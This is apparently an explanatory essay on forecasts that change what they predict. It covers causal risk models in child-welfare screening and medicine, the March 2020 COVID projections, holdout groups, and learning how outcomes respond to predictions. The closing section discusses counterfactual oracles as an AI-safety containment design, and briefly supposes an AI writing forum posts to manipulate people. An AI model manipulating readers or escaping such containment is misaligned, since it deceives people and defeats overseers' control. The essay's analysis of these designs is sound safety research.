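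Nobody knows what would have happened to the investigated families without an investigation, so the researchers compared the models' predictions with social workers' decisions. They reasoned that competent social workers would place a child outside the home only in the most dangerous cases, offer services in the next most dangerous, and so on down to the calls they screened out. The second model's predicted risks followed this order, and the ordinary model's did not. If the agency had investigated the riskiest half of calls, which is about its present rate, the ordinary model would have led it to screen out almost half of the cases in which a child was later placed outside the home. The second model would have led it to investigate 73% of them. The ordinary model's score predicted placement slightly worse than chance.

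This supports the second model, though less firmly than it may appear. The agency itself decides on placement, so a model could match its decisions by sharing the staff's errors. Exchangeability also has to hold, which Coston and colleagues think may be reasonable to assume here because the records contain most of what the workers knew when they decided.

The same confusion can make a fair model look unfair. Coston and colleagues give the example of a school that tutors students whom a model expects to fail an exam. Tutoring always works, but it clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend. Suppose there are 100 boys and 100 girls, and 40 of each would fail without a tutor. The model flags those 80 students, and the 40 flagged boys get tutoring and pass. Judged by the exam results, the model appears to have wrongly flagged 40 of the 100 boys who passed and none of the 60 girls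 who passed. But it correctly identified every student who needed help, and a school that adjusted it to remove the apparent bias would flag fewer boys who need a tutor.

Coston and colleagues prove that equal rates by the usual measure imply equal rates without treatment only under conditions they consider unlikely. In their experiments, an existing method for making models fairer could widen the gap it was meant to close. In the hotline data, the second model appeared badly calibrated by race on the usual test, meaning that its forecasts matched outcome rates better for one group than for another. On the doubly robust test, it was well calibrated for both black and white families.

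### Confounders that are missing when someone has to decide

*Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding* (Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, 2020) uses the term *runtime confounding* for cases where the training records contain all the confounders but the finished model may use only some of them. For example, a hotline worker needed a risk score during the call. The call may have contained the most important facts, but the agency's software could not process speech in time. The agency also didn't want race as an input, although race may have influenced past decisions. The training records contained both the call information and race.

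The usual practice is to drop the forbidden information from the training data and fit a model to the cases that received the decision being studied. In the heart-attack example, suppose the doctor's software has no measure of severity. A model fitted to the untreated patients' records, with severity removed, gives 25%, which is too low.

Coston and colleagues instead train in two stages. The first-stage model may use all the information, and predicts 20% for mild cases and 40% for severe ones. The second-stage model is trained to predict the first model's output from the permitted information alone, using all patients, treated or not. For a patient whose severity is unavailable to the software, it predicts 30%. In their preferred version, they apply a doubly robust correction to the first-stage predictions before training the second model. The method keeps forbidden inputs out of the final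 model, and it lets developers make the first model as complex as they like while keeping the second simple enough for staff to understand.

They tested the methods on over 30,000 Allegheny County calls, predicting which families would be offered services if workers opened an investigation. The estimated squared error was 0.290 for the usual practice, 0.249 for the plain two-stage method and 0.248 for the doubly robust one. The two-stage and doubly robust results are too close to separate, so nearly all of the gain came from using the hidden information in training.

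On simulated data, the doubly robust version usually did best when confounding was present. In one experiment its squared error was 11.1, compared with 12.3 for the plain two-stage method and 16.6 for the usual practice. But with random forests, which average many decision trees, and little confounding, the usual practice did best. The two-stage method has to estimate more quantities, and the errors in those estimates can outweigh the bias it removes. It also can't correct for a confounder that is missing from the training records.

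### Work from 2025 and 2026

Many patients return for a new forecast every few years, having started treatments since the last one. The model can then count a drug's benefit twice. Suppose a patient's untreated risk is 30% and her blood-pressure drug has brought it down to 15%. If the model starts with a forecast of 20% because her blood pressure is now lower, then halves it because she takes the drug, she will be told 10% instead of 15%.

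*A flexible approach to sequential prediction under intervention* (2026) compares several models built for repeated visits. For blood-pressure drugs, a simpler model gave risks that were inconsistent over time, and a second model corrected this. A third allowed several interventions at once, but its forecasts were further from the observed risks, with an average gap of 0.005, or half a percentage point. Combining an ordinary forecasting model with a separate model of the interventions reduced the average gap to 0.001.

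Hospital records also have gaps, because staff tend to measure some patients more often than others, and the decision to take a measurement can itself affect treatment. *Evaluating the impact of longitudinal treatment strategies* (2026) extends weighting, the g-formula and a third method to such data. The weights are meant to create a population in which treatment does not depend on a patient's past condition or on past decisions to measure it. The methods also cover strategies that leave doctors some latitude, such as mechanical ventilation strategies that let treatment take its natural course for a while. Flexible strategies are closer to what hospitals do, and Keogh and van Geloven suggest that realistic descriptions of a strategy can help with positivity, because more patients will have followed it.

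Guidance has also become more explicit about what developers should state. If a computer model that imitates an individual patient forecasts what would happen under another treatment, *From digital twins to clinically trustworthy twins* requires its developers to define the estimand through potential outcomes. They should also state their assumptions about when follow-up starts, who is eligible, how people came to be treated, whether they kept to the treatment, and which other events might happen before the outcome. *How to select predictive models for decision-making or causal inference* warns against switching the treatment variable in an ordinary model from "yes" to "no" and reading the difference as the treatment's effect. If doctors give a drug only to mild cases, for example, a useless drug may seem to work.

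Seyedsalehi, Scola and Fazel (2025), in *Precision psychiatry*, dispute an article's claim that any non-causal prediction model might be futile or even harmful. They call the claim overstated and misleading, because a clinical model's job is to predict an individual's probability of an outcome, and showing what would change the outcome is a separate task. They are right about many uses. The dialysis patient who wants to know her chance of surviving under current practice needs the ordinary forecast, not the hypothetical one. But the ordinary forecast misleads when someone uses it to decide on a treatment whose past effects it already includes.

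A more basic objection is that the hypothetical risk depends on strong, untestable assumptions. *Prediction meets causal inference* (van Geloven et al., 2020) cites critics who would therefore rather "stick to this world". The objection is a good reason to report the assumptions next to the number, and to prefer the ordinary forecast where it answers the question. But a doctor who avoids the hypothetical risk still has to decide whether to prescribe, and will probably treat the 18% forecast as the untreated risk. That assumes past treatment made no difference, which is false in the example.

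### A treatment in place of the forecast

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* recommends prediction under interventions to stop doctors' responses to a forecast from distorting the data that later models learn from. This works to the extent that the forecast affects outcomes through treatment. Suppose a model predicts a 30% risk without a drug and a 15% risk with it. If the 30% leads a doctor to prescribe the drug, both predictions still hold because each specifies the treatment. New records have to include the information behind the score, because the score now influences the doctor's decision to prescribe.

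Stating the intervention is not enough if the forecast can also affect the outcome in other ways. In the bank example, if the forecaster reports privately to a regulator who can guarantee deposits, the forecasts with and without a guarantee both hold, because they affect the bank only through the regulator's decision. If a newspaper prints them, they can also affect the bank through depositors, and stating the regulator's decision doesn't remove that influence. Similarly, a patient who hears that her untreated risk is 30% may quit smoking, and the forecast will then be too high for her even if she never takes the drug.

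These methods therefore remove a narrower influence than the one the oracle designs aim to remove. This influence is also easier to study, because the records usually include both people who received the intervention and people who did not. The newspaper that had always printed 0.25 had no years without a printed prediction to learn from, but a hospital has thousands of untreated patients and can often use records from before its model existed.

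Hospitals don't usually assign treatment at random. A counterfactual oracle chooses which cases to erase at random, which makes them comparable with the rest, but a hospital has to assume that treated and untreated patients with the same recorded characteristics are comparable. In the bank example, regulators might guarantee every bank in a crisis and none in a calm year. If a bank without a guarantee has a 0.30 chance of failure in a crisis and 0.05 in a calm year, and a guarantee halves that chance, 15% of the guaranteed banks will fail, compared with 5% of the others. Guarantees will then appear to triple the risk. Weighting can't correct this, because the records contain no crisis bank without a guarantee. To estimate the risk for such a bank, an analyst has to find a regulator who guaranteed only some banks in a crisis.

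## Whether no-influence forecasts stay useful once people act on them

Suppose a doctor reads that a patient has a 30% risk of a heart attack without treatment, and prescribes a drug that halves it. The forecast is useful to her because she needs to know the risk without the drug to decide whether to prescribe it. But only 15% of patients treated this way will have heart attacks, so a hospital manager who used the same forecast to prepare cardiac beds for 30% of them would have twice as many as the hospital needed. To plan beds, he needs a forecast of what will happen after everybody has responded.

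Whether a no-influence forecast is useful depends on what the reader is deciding. An editor deciding whether to print a forecast about the bank should compare 0.10, the chance of failure if the newspaper prints nothing, with 0.16, the chance if it prints 0.10. Once the forecast is in print, a regulator deciding whether to guarantee deposits should compare 0.16 with 0.05, the chance with a guarantee. A liquidator hiring staff for next year needs whichever of those two numbers matches the regulator's decision. Only the editor, or a regulator who sees the forecast privately, can use the no-influence forecast directly.

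### The projection of March 2020

*Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020), published on 16 March 2020, projected the course of the epidemic if neither governments nor individuals changed their behaviour. The researchers simulated people mixing in households, schools and workplaces. They assumed that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others on average, and that 0.9% of infected people would die. On these assumptions, 81% of people would catch the virus, and about 510,000 would die in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States.

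They also projected the results of several policies. The table gives their two-year figures for Britain. The ranges reflect how many intensive-care cases the government would wait for before starting general social distancing. British hospitals could provide roughly 5,000 intensive-care beds at most.

| Policy | Deaths | Peak demand for intensive-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | 180,000 |
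| Case isolation, household quarantine, general distancing | 85,000–98,000 | 9,700–11,000 |
| Case isolation, general distancing, school and university closure | 12,000–53,000 | 1,200–5,700 |
| All four measures | 8,700–39,000 | 1,200–4,900 |

A minister choosing a policy needed something like the forecast in the first row for comparison. But a hospital manager who planned for that forecast would have tried to find 180,000 beds, when the forecast under the strictest policy was fewer than 5,000.

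Even for the minister, who needed to know what would happen if the government did nothing, the first row was not quite the right baseline, because many people would have stayed at home anyway as deaths rose. Ferguson and colleagues themselves called it unlikely that people would not change their behaviour. If frightened people had halved the deaths on their own, to 255,000, the four measures at their least effective would have saved 216,000 lives rather than 471,000. The measures still look worthwhile. An error in the baseline that would ruin a plan can leave a decision unchanged, and the researchers found that the relative effectiveness of the policies hardly changed when they varied the fatality rate from 0.25% to 1%.

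The 510,000 figure is much harder to judge. The researchers' own range for the fatality rate, 0.4% to 1.4%, would give totals from about 230,000 to 790,000 if deaths changed in proportion. *Impact assessment of non pharmaceutical interventions NPIs to reduce COVID 19 mortality* (2020), a review on the website of Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, pointed out that early fatality estimates depended heavily on uncounted cases. A team at the London School of Hygiene and Tropical Medicine estimated that an unmitigated epidemic would cause 250,000 to 470,000 British deaths.

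Governments did act, so the recorded deaths could not show which estimate was best. Imperial College London's *Lockdown and school closures in Europe may have prevented 3.1m deaths* describes a later comparison of observed deaths in 11 countries with a model's prediction for the same countries without interventions. NIHR Imperial BRC's *Non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (2020) estimates that 470,000 of the deaths averted by 4 May were British. This estimate of what the policies achieved can't confirm the March projection, because the number of deaths without interventions again comes from a model. The two models also seem to disagree on timing. In March the researchers expected daily deaths to peak after about three months, while the later figure implies that nearly half a million people would have died by early May.

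### A traffic forecast

Drivers are also deciding whether to act, but the no-influence forecast is wrong for them. Suppose 4,000 drivers choose between a motorway, which takes 20 minutes plus one for every 100 cars, and an old road, which takes 20 minutes plus one for every 50 cars. Without a forecast, 3,000 drivers take the motorway, which takes 50 minutes, and 1,000 take the old road, which takes 40. A radio station announces these times, and half the motorway drivers switch. The motorway now takes 35 minutes and the old road 70.

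Each driver needed to know how long each road would take after the other drivers had heard the announcement. Announcing the fixed point, at which both roads take about 47 minutes, would have been more useful to them. The doctor's forecast works because it can affect the patient mainly through her own decision. A driver is one of thousands making the same decision and controls almost none of the response to the announcement.

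### Two projections for each person

Zezulka and Genin consider public bodies that predict how people will fare in order to decide whom to help. These bodies usually predict outcomes as accurately as possible and then distribute the help. But the help changes the outcomes, which makes the predictions performative, so the usual tests of accuracy no longer show whether a prediction is useful for the decision.

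One of their two main examples, adapted from a case in Austria, is an employment service that predicts who will become long-term unemployed. Caseworkers use the scores to fill a limited number of training places. Some officials, the "hawks", would reserve places for people at moderate risk because they think training is wasted on the hardest cases, while the "doves" would start with those at highest risk. In Swiss data, Zezulka and Genin found that high-risk workers had been less likely to get the most effective courses, although they would have benefited the most. Their risk was high partly because they had not been trained. Under the hawks' policy, these workers would again go without training and stay unemployed, which would make the forecast look accurate. The asthmatic pneumonia patients are the opposite case, because if doctors sent them home, the deaths would at least show that the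 model was wrong.

Zezulka and Genin reject two ways of managing the influence. One is to anticipate it and publish the fixed point, the forecast that stays accurate once people act on it. For the asthmatics, that would mean predicting a moderate risk, so that doctors give moderate care and the patients do only moderately well. The forecast would be accurate, but the patients would do worse than they would with more care.

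The other option is to let the consequences shape the forecast. Modellers might lean towards the less harmful error, but that doesn't protect against a harmful forecast that comes true. They might also choose scores to prompt the decisions they want. In an invented case, modellers who know that caseworkers in Graz favour moderate-risk people give more unemployed women there a moderate score. This works until the caseworkers notice the shift and start to discount the scores. Or the modellers might train a system directly on the goal, so that it lists the hundred workers whom training would help most, or the hundred neediest. People who disagree about a particular worker can then each point to a list, but neither list shows how much the worker would gain from training or how badly he would do without it.

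They trace the trouble to the sentence "this worker is high risk", which can mean "whatever you do", "unless you intervene" or "if you proceed as usual". An ordinary model estimates the last of these. If D is 1 for people who get training and 0 for everyone else, its target is

Y = Y¹D + Y⁰(1 − D),

where Y¹ and Y⁰ are the outcomes with and without training. A caseworker can easily take the result to mean that the worker is a hopeless case. Zezulka and Genin would report estimates of both Y⁰ and Y¹, which they call projections to distinguish them from forecasts of what will actually happen.

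Suppose one worker has a 70% risk of long-term unemployment without training and 40% with it, and a second has risks of 80% and 78%. A dove who saw only the risks without training would choose the second worker. With all four numbers, she can see that training would hardly help the second worker, and a hawk can see that the first is both at high risk and likely to benefit from training. Zezulka and Genin call predictions *decision-supportive* if they let a person weigh the options by her own values, and *discourse-supportive* if they also let her weigh them by other people's. They argue that such predictions can be "public reasons", considerations that people with different values can all accept as a plausible basis for a policy. In their Swiss analysis, training the highest-risk workers first narrowed the gap between men and women without raising unemployment overall, so hawks and doves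 could have supported the same policy.

The projections also help planners after the service decides whom to train. If 60 of 100 workers like the first one get a training place, about 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 70 = 52 of them will stay unemployed.

This argument assumes that reporting the two numbers changes the decision without changing the numbers. Zezulka and Genin note that this could fail if a doctor who reads that a patient will do well in hospital becomes careless, or if a patient who overhears a grim projection responds worse to treatment. They think institutions can usually avoid both problems by having different people make the decision and provide the treatment, and by keeping projections private or sharing them with appropriate care. That is plausible for an employment office but not for a newspaper or an epidemic projection. They also set aside predictions that affect whole populations,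 so their argument doesn't support printing 0.10 in a newspaper.

A harder objection in these cases is that helping one person can affect another's outcome. Suppose a town has 50 vacancies and the service trains 100 people. Training may then change who gets the jobs more than how many people find one. The first worker's 40% would be right if he alone took the course, but the projected benefits would add up to more jobs than exist. This error does the most damage when officials compare whole policies, which is what they want the projections for.

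The two numbers may also be impossible to estimate, because the estimates depend on exchangeability, which nobody can test, and there are no data on a course of action that nobody has taken. Grote and Buchholz, cited by Zezulka and Genin, conclude that these difficulties favour ordinary forecasts. Some decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, need only a forecast. Zezulka and Genin answer that methods are improving, and that in case studies by Sharma and Wilder, choosing people directly by projected outcomes was usually more effective. Zezulka and Genin leave open how often ordinary forecasts do harm.

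### Right forecasts that look wrong

If doctors prescribe the drug to 1,000 patients whose forecast risk without it is 30%, 150 will have heart attacks instead of 300, and the forecast will look twice as high as it should be. Suppose a faulty model gives the same patients an untreated risk of 15%. The doctors still prescribe the drug, because 15% is above their threshold of 7.5%, and 150 patients again have heart attacks. A hospital that compared both models' forecasts with the outcomes would discard the correct model. The faulty model's error would show only in patients it puts below the threshold. Patients with a true risk of 12%, for example, would get a forecast of 6%, the doctors would withhold the drug, and twice as many as predicted would have heart attacks.

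Forecasts that push outcomes towards themselves cause the same confusion. Once published, the bank's no-influence forecast of 0.10 looks too low, while a published forecast of 0.25, the fixed point, looks exactly right. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, forecasts of 26 companies' profits were accurate only when nobody read them.

*Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, a survey, argues that an effective system for warning schools which pupils may drop out should make some of its own predictions wrong, because the pupils it flags get help and stay. A system whose warnings keep coming true may therefore be accurate but useless. The survey lists more versatile tests for such effects as future work.

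A fair check compares each forecast with cases that met its condition. A hospital can reweight its untreated patients, as in the clinical studies, but if doctors follow the score closely, the hospital will soon have no untreated high-risk patients to reweight.

### Withholding the score from some patients

A randomly chosen holdout group solves this, although it measures the risk without the score, not the risk without the drug, since its doctors still treat patients as they think best. Suppose doctors without a score give the drug to 80% of these patients, so that 18% have heart attacks, and doctors with a score give it to everyone, so that 15% do. Each held-out patient's risk is then three percentage points higher. Measuring the 18% with a standard error of one point takes about 1,480 held-out patients and leads to about 44 extra heart attacks.

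Whether a holdout group is worthwhile depends on how many people its result protects. If an outdated score would raise everyone's risk by 0.1 percentage points, correcting it prevents 100 heart attacks a year among 100,000 patients, but only 10 among 10,000. A smaller health service could accept a standard error of two percentage points, which requires holding out about 370 patients and leads to 11 extra heart attacks, or it could share a holdout group with neighbouring services.

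Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues defend holdouts by arguing that the alternatives spread the error over the whole population. They draw the holdout as late as possible before each update so that the new score reflects recent patients. They also warn that regulation may let the bias from refitting a score to treated patients go unnoticed. When they wrote, American rules allowed developers to update a risk model without new approval, whereas the European Union treated each update as a new model.

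A holdout still puts particular patients at a disadvantage. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) examines holdouts under the usual principles of medical ethics (doing good, avoiding harm, respecting patients' choices, and justice) and compares them with randomised trials. One difference seems to count against holdouts. Doctors who run a trial of a new drug usually don't know whether the drug is better, but a hospital whose score already works knows that held-out patients will do worse on average. The justification has to be the benefit to later patients, and it is easier to accept if patients are chosen at random and nobody is held out repeatedly.

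If patients can refuse to join the holdout and most of the sickest do, the holdout no longer represents all patients. Doctors who see scores for some patients may also learn from them how to treat patients in the holdout. A hospital system could avoid this second problem by withholding scores from whole hospitals, but it would then have only a handful of independent units to compare.

None of this is possible for a projection like that of March 2020. A government can't hide a published projection from a random tenth of the country, and even if it could, infections would spread between that tenth and everyone else.

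### Publishing a fixed point or a menu

A publisher who wants forecasts that match what happens can issue the fixed point, the forecast that stays accurate after people act on it. This suits drivers and liquidators but not the doctor. If there are several fixed points, the publisher has to choose one.

A menu gives one forecast for each action, as the table of epidemic policies does. Ministers can compare rows, and once they have chosen, hospital managers can plan from the row that applies. But only that row can be checked against what happens. Menus also grow quickly. The five measures that Ferguson and colleagues considered allow 32 combinations, even before anyone chooses starting dates. Newspapers and their readers may remember only the most frightening row. And the forecast for the bank without a guarantee would still depend on what the newspaper prints.

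### Learning the response function from records

The remaining option is to estimate how the outcome depends on the forecast. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when past records are enough to learn

𝔼(Y | X = x, do(Ŷ = ŷ)),

the expected outcome for a case with characteristics x if somebody publishes the prediction ŷ. For the bank, this is h(p). They train a second model that takes the first model's prediction as an input, along with the characteristics, and predicts the outcome. Its user can then ask what would happen under a new forecasting model before anybody publishes its forecasts.

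They first show how much error comes from leaving the prediction out of the model. If a prediction's effect on the outcome has strength α, a model fitted under the old predictions and used under new ones has an extra squared error of α² times the average squared distance between the old and new predictions. Suppose the newspaper has always printed 0.25 for the original bank and now prints 0.10. With α = 0.6, the extra error is 0.36 × 0.0225 = 0.0081, which is the square of the 0.09 gap between the 25% failure rate in the old records and the 16% rate that now follows.

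Including the prediction as a model input doesn't automatically help. Suppose the newspaper prints a failure forecast, p, of 0.25 for ordinary banks and 0.75 for weak ones, and banks fail at those rates. If a bank's chance of failure without a forecast, x, is 0.1 for ordinary banks and 0.3 for weak ones, then x + 0.6p, 2.5x and p all fit the records exactly. The forecast is computed from x, so the two never vary separately. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that records gathered under any such fixed rule can't identify the effect of predictions without further assumptions. In their experiment on this case, the model that included the old prediction relied on it entirely, and under a new predictor it did worse than a model trained without the predictions.

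They identify three situations in which the records are enough:

- **The predictions contain random noise.** Suppose the newspaper adds or subtracts 0.05 by lot, so that ordinary banks get 0.20 or 0.30. They fail 22% or 28% of the time, which gives a slope of 0.6. It takes about 415 banks in each group before this difference reaches two standard errors. Some organisations already add noise to protect privacy, but a lender could hardly assign interest rates at random.
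- **The forecasting formula is more complicated than the world.** Suppose failures would rise in a straight line with bad loans if nobody published anything, but the newspaper's formula also includes the square of bad loans. Any curve in the failures must then come from depositors' reactions. If the formula adds 2x² and the failures show an extra 1.2x², the effect is 0.6. The inference is wrong if bad loans do compounding damage of their own.
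- **The predictions come in steps.** If the newspaper rounds to the nearest tenth, two banks with almost identical loans can get 0.2 and 0.3. The jump in failures between them, 0.06, measures the effect. It applies to banks far from the boundary only if forecasts affect strong and weak banks equally.

The researchers tested these conditions on census data about income, with simulated reactions added so that they knew the true effect. In all three situations, the second model predicted outcomes under a new predictor about as well as a model trained on that predictor's own data. Its errors grew as the new predictions moved further from the old ones, and the researchers recommend changing predictors gradually. The simulated reactions followed formulas that met the conditions, so the experiments can't show how often real records meet them.

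Their method also assumes that a prediction about one person affects only that person, which is doubtful for banks, since a run on one can frighten the depositors of another. It needs records of what the old model predicted, which public datasets seldom include. It also can't directly recover the no-influence forecast. A newspaper that has always printed forecasts between 0.20 and 0.30 has records of h only in that range. To get from those records to the no-influence forecast of 0.10, an analyst must assume that the line stays straight down to zero and that depositors would react to no forecast as they would to a printed zero.

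Later work has extended the method. The *Past and Future* survey mentions a 2024 approach that borrows from control theory to estimate these effects from users' repeated interactions with an online platform. Zezulka and Genin cite a construction by Kim and Perdomo that is close to what the hawks and doves would need. It is built from randomised trial data and can predict the results of any policy in an agreed set and score them by any of several agreed goals.

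A newspaper that knew h would still have to decide what to print. If it printed the formula, depositors who understood it would work out that the probability consistent with their own reactions is 0.25. The estimate is more useful to an editor or a regulator than to the public.

### Good questions for an oracle

A counterfactual oracle is an AI that predicts what would happen if no one read its answer, so its answers may be of little use to people who do read them. Armstrong (2019), in *Contest*, offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to put to oracles, and warned that a counterfactual oracle's answer "might not even mean anything real to us". The entries show which questions could still get useful answers.

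Armstrong's sample question asked for Google's share price a month later. Suppose the shares trade at 100 and the oracle answers 120. If one small investor reads this privately and buys, the answer stays about right. If everybody reads it, traders may bid the price up towards 120 the same day. The answer might still be roughly right a month later, but nobody could profit from it by then. Armstrong suggested that such answers would show Google's true value and help remove noise from the market. That seems too hopeful, since the oracle predicts what traders who haven't seen its answer would pay, including the effect of any fad among them.

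Another entry would ask for the transcript of a future political debate to help one candidate prepare. The first transcript shows how the opponent answers an unprepared candidate, so it becomes outdated once the candidate changes tactics. The entrant proposed asking again after each round of preparation, until the candidate wins consistently or an erasure occurs.

Forecasts of harm that people can prevent keep their value better. Dai proposed asking for the contents of future newspapers and journals, partly to learn of disasters in time to prepare for them. Readers can't stop an earthquake, but they can evacuate the city, and if the predicted deaths then don't occur, the forecast has served its purpose. Dai noted that the oracle can't foresee a disaster bad enough to destroy it or the mechanism that scores it, so a reassuring answer could be misleading.

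Some forecasts predict what a process would conclude if people carried it out. One entrant suggested predicting the votes of a citizens' assembly modeled on Ireland's assembly on abortion. A government that reads the prediction and never convenes the assembly still learns what 99 ordinary people would probably have decided after long discussion. The prediction would lack the assembly's authority, though, and publishing it before a real assembly met could sway the vote.

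Armstrong gave the prize for counterfactual oracles to Dai. In *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!* (2020), he wrote that the best suggestions had the oracle report what people would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. Dai proposed that the oracle predict the best future posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for research on AI safety, and be scored on how similar its predictions are to the real top posts. A valid proof in a predicted post stays valid even though reading it early changes what the forum's members write. Readers can also check the proof immediately, whereas they can't check a forecast of a month-end share price until the month is over.

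The arguments still need checking, because the oracle imitates whoever would have written the posts. When a commenter asked what would happen if another AI had written some of them to manipulate people, Dai suggested using a private forum inside a research team. The team must also be willing to write a month's posts without help whenever a question ends in an erasure, say one time in a hundred, or the oracle has nothing to predict.
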